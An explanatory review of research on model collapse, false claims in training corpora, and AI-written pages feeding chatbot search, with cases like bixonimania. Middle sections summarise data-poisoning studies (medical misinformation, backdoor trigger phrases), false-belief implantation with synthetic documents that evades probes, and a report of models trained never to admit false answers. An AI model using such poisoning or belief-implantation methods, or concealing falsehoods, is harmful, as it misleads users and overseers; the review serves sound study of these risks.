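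Now suppose each chartmaker averages all the measurements so far, real and invented. The newest batch is half of the total in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on, so each new error counts for less. The expected squared error is

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²),

which never reaches 1.65*E*. After ten generations it is 1.55*E*, compared with 10*E* under replacement.

*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) strengthened earlier results for simple cases of this kind by proving that collapse is practically certain, not just true on average, unless the data grow fast enough or the old data are kept. But keeping old data doesn't make later estimates better. The tenth chartmaker's average, based on 1,000 measurements, is still less accurate than the first chartmaker's, based on 100.

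*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) reports that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This seems to contradict Gerstgrasser because the two use "collapse" differently. Here it means an error that doesn't grow with each generation but limits how much additional data can help. If 1% of a chartmaker's measurements are ten miles too far east, his average will be a tenth of a mile too far east, and more measurements from the same mixture won't correct it. The paper also reports that larger models can be affected more when the synthetic data differ a lot from the real data.

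The results also depend on technical assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) considers maximum likelihood, a standard method that picks the model under which the observed data are most probable. It finds that collapse can be avoided under the usual assumptions, even if real data shrink towards zero as a share of the accumulated data. It also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

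In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues object to how researchers use the term "model collapse". *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* had already listed at least four phenomena that researchers study under this name, including errors that grow without limit and output that shrinks to one or a few types. Schaeffer and colleagues also complain that papers often omit how long collapse takes. In the sampling example, the time until only one fact is left grows in proportion to the sample size, so it would take thousands of generations with samples of 1,000 and vastly more with a real training corpus. They conclude that total collapse "poses virtually no present threat" if we take this model at face value.

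They are right about total collapse, but the loss of individual facts is more worrying. In the same example, 37% of the facts disappear in the first generation. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that people may care more about how quickly rare information is lost.

### Adding new human text

Old human text can preserve only the facts it contains, so if a fact was missing from the original sample, someone has to write it down again before a model can learn it. In Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the Berkeley professor Dan Klein asks what will fuel future models if people stop creating knowledge "independent of these models".

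Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculated how much new human text a model needs. In their simplified language model, each generation learns from *n* items. A share *α* of these is new human text, and the previous model wrote the rest. If *R* is the first model's expected squared error, then in each generation

new error = *R* + (1 − *α*)² × (*n* − 1)/*n* × previous error.

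The first term is the sampling error that every generation makes afresh, and the second is what it inherits. The error eventually settles at

*R* / (1 − (1 − *α*)² × (*n* − 1)/*n*).

For a large training set, this gives:

| New human text in each generation | Eventual error, compared with the first model |
|---|---|
| 100% | The same |
| 76% | 1.06 times |
| 50% | 1.33 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times |
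| 1% | 50 times |
| None | *n* times |

If synthetic text made up 24% of the training set, the share Visokay and colleagues found among web pages, the error would end up only 6% higher. At Graphite's 50%, it would be a third higher. These figures are only a rough guide, because AI-edited pages still contain information from people and developers don't train on every page equally. Common words also dominate this measure of error, so a small rise could hide a large loss of rare facts.

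Training on a mix of human and synthetic text can still improve a model. If the human share stays above some minimum and each training set is larger than the last, the error falls towards zero, even if nobody identifies the synthetic text. This also holds if the human share shrinks slowly. For example, the share in round *t* can be proportional to 1/*t*, as long as the size of the training set is proportional to *t*². Without any new human text, another round of training can't be expected to improve the model.

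Bakshi and Chakraborty's introduction contains an error of the kind Greenberg found in medical papers. They cite the study of Wikipedia articles for the claim that language models contributed to "5% of Wikipedia", but the study's estimate of 4.36% covered only articles created in a single month.

### Filtering and using synthetic text

A developer can raise the share of human-written text in a training collection by filtering out text that a detector classes as AI-written. If half of the collection is synthetic and the detector is wrong 2% of the time in each direction, the text that passes will be 98% human. But detectors are less reliable on the newest models' output. The researchers He and Govindan used a free detector that misses much of this output, and running a commercial one that catches it would have cost over 300 times as much. Detectors also tend to flag human text that models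 have memorized. He and Govindan's program classed a website that hosts the Bible as AI-written.

Developers don't always want to remove synthetic text. Dolezal and colleagues note that the later stages of training already rely mostly on newly generated data or data from interactive environments. Synthetic text can teach a model something new if developers filter it using a check from outside the model. For example, they might keep only programs that pass their tests. Rephrasing a human-written page can also help, since the facts come from the page and the model supplies only the wording, although the model may introduce mistakes.

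He and colleagues found that producing more synthetic medical records did not prevent collapse, but mixing in real records and filtering the synthetic ones for quality preserved much of the variety. This is encouraging, but the study further trained existing models on a narrow subject, which is very different from training a large model on the whole web. Bakshi and Chakraborty write that nobody has thoroughly evaluated how well filtering prevents collapse.

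### Models that learn from one another

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) asks whether a model's own output can prevent it from learning at all. In the paper's game, an opponent secretly chooses a language, meaning a set of valid sentences, and reveals examples one at a time. After each example, the model produces a sentence of its own. It wins if, from some point on, all its sentences are valid and new. In the version with replay, the opponent can also present any sentence the model has already produced, even an invalid one.

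Training on AI-written text has the same problem as circular confirmation. When a sentence the model produced appears among its training examples, the model can't distinguish its own guess from a real example.

How much replay matters depends on what counts as winning. Replay does no harm when a fixed number of examples is enough for every language in a family, but it can make a winnable game unwinnable when the number needed varies from language to language. If the model only has to succeed eventually, replay is harmless for any family whose languages can be numbered one, two, three and so on, but not for some larger families. These proofs assume an opponent who picks the worst possible examples, so they show what can go wrong in principle, not how much replay harms real models.

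Models also learn from each other's output. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, treats this as an epidemic in which contaminated text infects models and infected models contaminate more text. As with a disease, contamination persists if its reproduction number is above 1. Wang calculates this as

√(*a* × *b* / (*c* × *d*)),

where *a* is the rate at which models contaminate collections of text and *b* the rate at which those collections contaminate models. The rates at which contaminated collections and models are cleaned up or go out of use are *c* and *d*. Three scenarios give reproduction numbers of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63.

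Wang calls these scenarios illustrative, and they are weak evidence about the real web. One input is an estimate that up to 74% of new pages contain AI text. This appears to be the Ahrefs figure, which includes pages with only a little AI text. The model also counts a collection as infected only once it has enough synthetic text to make language models trained on it measurably worse, so it can't be used to determine whether the web has reached that point.

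Wang also trained GPT-2 more than a thousand times to test whether synthetic text does less harm when it comes from several models. Using several models helped slightly when all the training text was synthetic, but not when half of it was human. Kim and colleagues found that different models share many errors, which may explain why mixing their output helps so little.

### Lost facts and phantom islands

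Mapmakers who copied a phantom island usually copied the real coasts around it too, so the main damage was the false land they added. Model collapse mainly removes rare true content. That loss is harder to notice, because a captain could sail to a phantom island's position and find water, but a reader can detect a missing fact only by comparing the new text with an older record that still contains it.

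Copying maps can also remove information, and training on AI-written text can also add errors. Mapmakers who copied the Mountains of Kong removed d'Anville's note that nobody knew the country. Shumailov and colleagues found that later generations of a model produced some text that the original model would never produce. The output included blue-tailed jackrabbits, which, like Sandy Island, do not exist.

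So far, there is better evidence that the web is becoming less varied than that it is becoming less accurate. Dolezal and colleagues compared monthly samples of new pages from August 2022 to May 2025. In months with more AI text, pages were more alike in meaning (correlation 0.47), and AI-written pages resembled one another 33% more than human-written pages did. The share of false statements did not change significantly, but with so few samples, the study could easily have missed a small change.

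In medicine, leaving a finding out of a report can amount to a false statement. He et al. describe a patient with a slightly collapsed lung whose AI-assisted reports repeatedly say "no acute findings". A model trained on those reports will treat such a lung as normal. In their experiments, the models' rate of false reassurance about dangerous conditions tripled to 40%.

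## When does a false claim in training text become a claim the model makes?

Every large training corpus contains false statements, and a model trained on it repeats only some of them. Researchers have traced one such error, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", from printed pages into several models. The phrase sounds like a laboratory technique but has no meaning.

### Vegetative electron microscopy

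In November 2022 a Russian chemist commented on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, about the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in an article in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found the phrase in several more papers, mostly by authors from Iran, and suggested that it came from a two-column article from 1959. In that article, "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the gap would have joined them.

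Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, report two bad scans of this kind, both of 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. They also trace "vegetative electron microscopy" to a second origin, two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 that used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, apparently because the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Scanning electron microscopy is a common technique, so the Iranian researchers had probably mistranslated its name.

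The three researchers, from Queensland University of Technology, had language models continue passages from the old papers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The 17 most likely continuations from one version of GPT-3.5 all contained the phrase. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it.

The team compared the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* points out that they could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training data, because GPT-3 also has over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. A small model might have seen the bad scan and failed to memorise it.

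The test is good evidence that the later models had learned the phrase, but weaker evidence that they put it into scientific papers. The 2017 and 2019 papers were published before GPT-3. If chatbots had supplied most of the later cases, the authors should have come from many countries, but most were from Iran, where the mistranslation is easiest to make. Magazinov suspects that a model produced the phrase and a network of fraudsters then copied it from one another's papers. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

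The publisher Elsevier told Retraction Watch that its editor had accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was cellulose made by bacteria. The publisher later issued a correction.

Nobody seems to have published the same test on the models of 2026, so it is unclear whether they still produce the phrase. A newer model could have learned from the news coverage that the phrase is nonsense and still use it to continue the old passage, because the coverage and the scan are separate documents.

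### Copies as votes

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Suppose that a share *p* of the documents that answer some question give the same false answer and the rest give the true one. If the model gives the false answer a probability of *q*, its average loss, the number that training reduces, is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

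which is lowest when *q* = *p*. A model with nothing else to go on therefore gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the documents. Every copy counts as a full vote, even if all the copies came from one careless page. Developers often delete duplicate documents, which cancels some of these votes, but reworded copies remain.

Whether a model repeats a false claim depends on the claim's share of the documents on that question, which can be large even when the false documents are a tiny part of the corpus. If 20 websites copy a wrong date for a famous battle and 10,000 others have the right one, the wrong date's share is 0.2%. For a village church that only five other websites mention, the same 20 copies would make up 80%. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models do badly on facts that few of their training documents mention, so a model is also less likely to learn the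 correct answer on these subjects.

The bad scans are an extreme case. Few web pages are likely to reproduce a 1950s passage about bacterial spores, and if they all derive from the same faulty scan, the training text contains only the wrong continuation.

### How many documents does it take?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured this by training finished models on false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, another model wrote up to 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, at about 500 tokens each. The researchers then trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on these documents and ordinary web pages. The model typically began to give the false answer after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens.

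Cui and colleagues used an invented dessert, Heritage Pie, as a trap, and it left a detectable trace after only 256 documents. Their models were much smaller and they measured a slight preference, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. But it must also have helped that nobody had written anything different about Heritage Pie, whereas many recipes say to bake a cake at 350°F.

For plausible claims, repeating a small set of documents many times worked about as well as training on a much larger set of different documents, with the amount of training held constant. Repetition worked less well for absurd claims. For one absurd claim, the model gave the false answer 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% of the time after training on 2,000 repeated ones.

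Models trained on paraphrases of a single text answered direct questions about a fact as well as models trained on many kinds of document, but they were much less likely to use the fact in tasks where it was only indirectly relevant. A false claim that websites copy word for word may therefore do less damage than one that writers keep elaborating, as they did with the Mountains of Kong.

Fewer false documents may be enough if they are present from the start of training. Alber and colleagues, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), replaced one training token in every 100,000 with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical statements. They scored as well on the usual medical tests as models trained on the unaltered data, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. The effect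 of such a small proportion is less surprising given that misinformation about a few medical topics can make up a much larger share of the text on those topics.

Also in 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic and partner organisations, found that the number of malicious documents needed to corrupt a model hardly grew with the model's size, even though larger models trained on far more text. The documents taught the model to respond in a certain way to a trigger phrase, and the study did not test whether a model could be taught a false claim in the same way. No other document in the corpus shows how to respond to a made-up trigger, so nothing contradicts the malicious ones. A false claim about vaccines competes with everything else written about vaccines, so the number of documents it needs probably grows with the corpus.

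### Scattered errors and consistent errors

A hundred writers on the web may each get a date wrong in a different way, or they may all copy the same wrong date. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the effect of this difference by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and at least once with a wrong one. In some training sets the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in others they all followed one false rule.

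He then measured how much probability the model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one his program could have generated. A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a 50% share if it had seen one right and one wrong solution, and 20% if it had seen one right and four wrong. These are the results for models with 86 million parameters:

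| Solutions to each problem in the training text | Share expected from frequency alone | Share measured |
|---|---|---|
| One correct, one with a random error | 50% | 56% |
| One correct, two with different random errors | 33% | 45% |
| One correct, four with different random errors | 20% | 36% |
| One correct, one following a consistent false rule | 50% | 49% |

Scattered errors largely cancel, mostly because they are divided among different wrong solutions. In the third row, four out of five solutions are wrong, but each wrong one gets at most about 16% on average, so the correct solution is still the most likely. When there was one correct and one wrong solution, the models also modestly preferred the correct one, by six to nine percentage points.

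That preference disappeared when the errors followed a single rule, and the result then depended on frequency. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When 80% followed it, that figure rose to 90%. An error that many pages have copied from one source is also consistent, so a model has no obvious way to filter it out.

Krestnikov found the same with ordinary prose. He took paragraphs from Wikipedia and made a second version of each, replacing every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and so on. Models trained on equal amounts of both preferred the real paragraph only 46–49% of the time, which is close to chance.

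The one exception was a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The truth had a slight edge over that rule (56% to 44%). Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. He makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger than his.

### Source labels and denials

A sailor could give less weight to an island that his chart marked "existence doubtful", or to a chart from a careless publisher. Language models usually have less information about their sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that developers train them on documents that aren't labeled by origin, so a model has to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones mainly by style. Researchers have trained some models with each document's web domain attached, but those models were small.

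Slocum and colleagues replaced the authorities cited in their false documents with famous people and institutions, then with invented ones, and then removed them altogether. None of these changes affected how well the model learned the false fact. Rewriting the documents in plain language instead of technical language weakened the effect on some tests. Earlier studies had found that models give more weight to text that looks formal or reliable. The results may not conflict, because all the documents in this experiment supported the same false claim. The experiment didn't test which source's claim a model learns when a respectable source and a dubious one disagree in the same training set.

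The researchers also put a warning at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the false statements. When asked about these documents, the model easily recognised that they were untrustworthy. But training on them still implanted the plausible facts almost as well as training without the warnings, and only the absurd facts were implanted less successfully. This is probably because most of each document still presented the false claim as true, and training rewarded the model for predicting all of that text.

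Labeling false facts as pretense did work. The researchers trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that it had learned the material as part of a role, separate from how it normally answers questions.

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes including false claims in a model's later training, each marked as false and paired with a correction. These would make up 5–10% of the tokens. Given how little the warnings achieved, the corrections may matter more than the labels, since they add true statements to the training text.

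Retractions show how models handle denials. When a journal retracts an article, the denial usually appears in a separate notice, while the article and the papers that cite it stay online. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles, without internet access. In 82%, 84% and 88% of cases, the models' answers stated that the article had not been retracted. When they correctly identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason.

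Among 34,070 articles that no journal had retracted, Thelwall found that the models falsely claimed a retraction only 28 times from titles and abstracts, and 55 times from the full text. A model's claim that an article has been retracted is therefore worth checking, but its claim that an article still stands is almost no evidence, because it makes the same claim about most retracted articles. Models probably miss less prominent retractions more often, since fewer people write about them.

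A model can also repeat the withdrawn claim itself. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeating a finding that has since been corrected in the scientific record.

### How firmly models hold false facts

A model might repeat a false statement when asked about it directly but not use it in other tasks. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested whether their models also applied the false fact elsewhere and maintained it when challenged. They asked the model trained on the false baking temperature to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

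Another false fact in the training documents was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, a finding the documents attributed to an invented researcher, Dr Elena Marconi. When asked to improve a badly performing trading program, the model designed it around the invented effect and cited Marconi's 2018 research. Someone who published that answer would have added another apparently independent source for the claim.

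The model mostly kept asserting the false claims when the researchers told it that its recent training had included a falsehood and asked it to reason from first principles. It also kept asserting them when a second model pointed out contradictions over four turns of conversation. Longer reasoning didn't help either. Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, switched positions partway through its reasoning at most about 10% of the time.

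Models abandon false facts more easily when the facts come from a prompt instead of from training. In the same study, models that had only received a false fact in their instructions often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to accept whatever facts their prompts contain. This worked better than prompting alone, but objections still changed the models' answers more easily than those of models trained on documents about the fact.

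Slocum's team also used a simple classifier that distinguishes true statements from false ones by the models' internal activity. It classed most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter classifier, built to find implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Inspecting a model may therefore miss plausible errors, which are also the hardest for people to notice.

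### Do larger models reject false claims?

One might expect a larger model to be harder to mislead because it has learned more that a false claim could contradict, and contradiction does offer some protection. When Slocum and colleagues taught a model that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, the model used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across all 24 of their false facts, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer was a good predictor of how firmly the claim took hold (r² of about 0.6).

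In several families of models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models accepted six false facts at least as readily as the smaller ones. GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study, accepted them very readily. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from the same amount of additional training.

These experiments used thousands of documents about a single fact, added after the main training. They are weaker evidence about a few false pages scattered through an entire corpus, where a large model's wider knowledge might matter more. Krestnikov mixed true and false solutions from the start of training and also found that larger models did little better, though he tested only up to about three billion parameters. The correct solution's share was 57% at both 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters when the errors were random, and it stayed at about 50% when the false solutions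 followed a consistent rule.

A model that rejected every implausible claim would also reject surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models go by what is true or by what sounds true. The researchers showed a model examples where the two agree, such as the obviously false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, then tested it on surprising truths and common misconceptions. As training went on, the model switched back and forth between going by what is true and going by what sounds true, instead of steadily improving.

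The same difficulty applies to corrections. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that a model can't distinguish a true update that contradicts its earlier training from a false claim. It also reports that training a model on facts it has good reason to reject can cause misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. This happened when the training text included instructions to give a false answer and never admit that it was false. The effect differed in size when the text described a coherent world in which the answer was true, so developers who update a model may need to consider how they present the new facts as well as whether they are true.

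## What happens when search tools and AI-written encyclopedias draw on AI text?

A false page can't affect a chatbot through training until a developer releases a new model, which takes months. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) compares models' release dates with the dates when their training text ends. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, trained on text up to 1 December 2025, and Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, trained on text up to January 2025.

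Chatbots can pick up new text much faster through retrieval than through training, because retrieval needs no new model. In February 2026 researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC news, and the best got over 90% right when the questions were multiple choice. A false page could reach a chatbot just as quickly.

False claims that a chatbot retrieves should also be easier to correct. Slocum and colleagues found that models abandon a false fact more readily when it comes from a prompt than when they learned it in training, and a chatbot stops receiving a page once the search tool stops returning it. But users often can't predict whether an answer will come from a search or from training, because chatbots are inconsistent about when they search, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

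### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania that supposedly caused sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into a language model. She told *Nature* that she chose the name because it sounded ridiculous. "Mania" is a psychiatric term, so any doctor should have known that no eye condition would have that name.

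Her team published a blog post about the condition on 16 March 2024. They posted two papers on a preprint server, on 26 April and 6 May, and made the fraud obvious in both. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, has a name that means roughly "lying loser" and works at a university that doesn't exist.

The second paper, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". The paper sorts their skin into lettered types, including Q and Z, although the real scale has six numbered types. Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are mostly green, yellow and red. The authors thank the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". Three of the nine references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published the word anywhere.

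Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates the first known chatbot answer to 13 April 2024, when Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as a rare condition. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light the same month, and that ChatGPT gave users answers on whether their symptoms fitted it. Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000, according to La Nación (2026). The second preprint doesn't include this figure. Perplexity may have taken it from the blog post, whose title was a question about how many people have bixonimania, or generated it without a source.

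Some of these answers came from asking about bixonimania by name. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. A patient would have had to continue well past the first suggestions to get this wrong diagnosis.

The invented disease also reached a medical journal. In November 2024 *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. The study found that patients with more severe darkening spent more time looking at screens. To help explain this result, the paper called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure", and cited a reference for this. Osmanovic Thunström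 thinks the article then made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, which would be a case of citogenesis.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it, after a *Nature* reporter asked about the disease. In *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, Tangermann quotes the retraction notice, which mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". *Nature* published its report on 7 April, and three days later the server withdrew the preprint by Izgubljenovic and colleagues for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

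### Did the chatbots learn it from search or from training?

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training. In her account, Common Crawl collected the posts and papers, and developers trained their models on Common Crawl. Tangermann writes that chatbots began repeating the claim within weeks after the team uploaded the fake studies.

Copilot first described the disease 13 days before the first preprint appeared, so it probably relied on the blog post, which was then four weeks old. Four weeks is far too short for a developer to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model. Copilot could search the web through Microsoft's Bing, so it is much more likely to have found the post that way. Retrieval is also much more likely for Perplexity, which is built around search.

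ChatGPT's answers are harder to explain. According to a review from about that time, reposted by BusinessGhana, the free version, ChatGPT 3.5, had no connection to the open internet. If someone asked that version about bixonimania by name, the disease probably didn't come from either search or training. The model may have treated the name in the question as a real condition and made up the rest. Paying users had a version that could search, and it's unclear which version gave the answers.

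Training could explain some of the later answers. A model trained on web text from after the spring of 2024 may well have learned about bixonimania from the posts, the preprints or the *Cureus* article.

In March 2026, ChatGPT answered a query from *Nature* by calling bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later it answered that the disease was real. OpenAI probably did not retrain the model in between. ChatGPT may have searched the web only one of the two times, or the answers may have differed by chance, since a model's answers to the same question can vary. In April, La Nación found that Copilot and Perplexity gave more cautious answers than before, though Perplexity still called bixonimania an "emerging term".

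After the *Nature* report, several chatbots began saying that the disease was invented. This doesn't show that they have become better at spotting invented diseases, because a search for bixonimania now returns articles about the hoax. In April 2024 the same search would have returned little except what one team had written, because doctors had never heard of the claim and so hadn't contradicted it.

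### Search results full of rewrites

Most questions already have plenty of pages written by people that answer them. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the Korean internet company Naver, tested what happens when AI-written pages compete with human-written ones. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from a standard collection and used Google to find ten web pages for each.

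GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model, then wrote 20 more pages per question, and each new page combined a random selection of the original ten. The researchers told the model to write like a specialist in search rankings and gave it distinctive keywords from the originals. They added the new pages one at a time, until 20 of the 30 pages for each question were synthetic.

At each stage they picked the ten best pages in two ways. One was BM25, a widely used formula that scores a page by the words it shares with the question, and the other was to have GPT-5-nano rank the pages. GPT-5-nano also wrote the answers, and a larger model, GPT-5-mini, graded them.

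| Synthetic share of all pages | Synthetic share of top ten (BM25) | Synthetic share of top ten (GPT-5-nano) | Correct answers (BM25) | Correct answers (GPT-5-nano) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

By the last stage, a synthetic page had about a 40% chance of reaching BM25's top ten, while an original page had a 19% chance. The higher ranking was partly justified, because about 67% of the synthetic pages gave the correct answer, compared with 52% of the originals. This is probably because a model that combines several pages can leave out some of their mistakes.

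Answer accuracy hardly changed, so a company that monitored only accuracy would have noticed no problem. But the 20 new pages all came from the same ten originals and contained no new evidence, which matters most to someone who wants to check an answer.

Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time, and a reader compares its answer with a second page that is also right 70% of the time. If the two make their mistakes independently, and give the same wrong answer in a tenth of the cases where both are wrong, then an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If both took the answer from the same original page, they always agree, but the answer is still right only 70% of the time, so checking the second page doesn't help the reader.

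Yu and colleagues call this a severe collapse in the diversity of sources. But they measured only the synthetic share, and the pages depended on one another because the researchers wrote them that way. On the real web, some AI-written pages contain information that a person supplied, so a search page that is 80% synthetic could have lost less diversity than this experiment suggests.

In a second test, the model wrote pages without seeing the originals, then replaced correct names and numbers with plausible false ones. These pages ranked much lower. When they made up 67% of the pool, they filled 19% of the places in BM25's top ten and less than 0.1% in GPT-5-nano's. The model that wrote the answers almost never cited them. Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68% to 66%, but in a test of 1,000 questions that difference could be due to chance.

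This suggests that search tools can rank good pages above false ones when good pages exist. There were none about bixonimania, and there are none about many obscure subjects, such as a village that exists only in a database.

### Answers that converge

Yu and colleagues generated all their synthetic pages from the original ones. In practice, people also publish what a chatbot told them, and the chatbot may then find those pages when it searches. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is a common name for answering from retrieved documents.

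The researchers began with 1,019 questions and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in answering them. Some questions asked for a list, such as the best restaurants in a city, and others asked for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. The researchers left out questions with a single correct answer, because answers to those should agree.

In each round a model answered the question ten times. It then expanded one or more of the answers into an online article, with instructions not to change the content, and the article became a source for the next round. Druck and Smith tried three versions:

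- **Replace all:** new articles replaced every source in each round, for 10 rounds.
- **Replace one:** a new article replaced one original source in each round, for 20 rounds.
- **Search:** the new articles joined the originals in a pool, and a search tool chose the ten most relevant passages, for up to 30 rounds.

They measured variety by counting the different words and items, such as restaurants, in each round's ten answers. They also compared the order in which answers listed items, and had GPT-5.2 judge whether pairs of answers were paraphrases. They counted a list question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same items, and an advice question as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every pair it checked to be paraphrases.

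| Version and model | List questions collapsed, first round | Last round | Advice questions collapsed, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace one, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Replace one, Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 80% | 7% | 69% |
| Replace one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 92% | 11% | 98% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |
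| Search, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 74% | 8% | 83% |

Across all 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. No control runs without the model's own articles collapsed. One article was often enough to start a collapse. After a single source was replaced, 23% of the list questions had collapsed, nearly as many as when new articles replaced every source (29%).

Part of the cause is the same loss through sampling that drives model collapse. In one simulation, GPT-5.2 answered a question about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. One streamer appeared in only two of the first ten answers, so an article based on one of those answers, picked at random, would have had an 80% chance of leaving him out. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. Nine runs of the same question ended with nine different sets of streamers. Chance had decided much of the final answer in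 each run, but a user who asked repeatedly would have taken the consistent answer for a settled opinion.

The other cause is that the models cited their own articles more often than those articles' share of the sources would predict. Druck and Smith report that the pattern persisted after they allowed for differences in quality.

The simulations probably exaggerate the speed of collapse. They added no new human-written pages as they ran, and each model read only the original pages and its own articles, whereas the web contains the output of many models. Since the questions had no single right answer, the results show a loss of variety but are weak evidence about accuracy. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) points out that Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which advises companies on becoming more visible in AI search. A finding that one article can change a chatbot's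 recommendations is good for that business. Druck and Smith have published their raw data, so others can check it.

### Do search tools prefer AI text?

Druck and Smith also ran an AI detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions. It classified 38.9% of them as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The share was higher for list questions (45.8% in June) than for advice questions (27.5%).

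These figures are well above most estimates for web pages of all ages, but they don't prove that ChatGPT's search is biased towards AI text. Many of the questions were about the best products or businesses, and marketers have good reason to produce such lists with AI. If half the pages on a subject are AI-written, about half the results from an unbiased search tool will be too. Search tools may also favour recent pages, which are more often AI-written. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what share of the relevant pages was AI-written, as Yu and colleagues did for their artificial pool.

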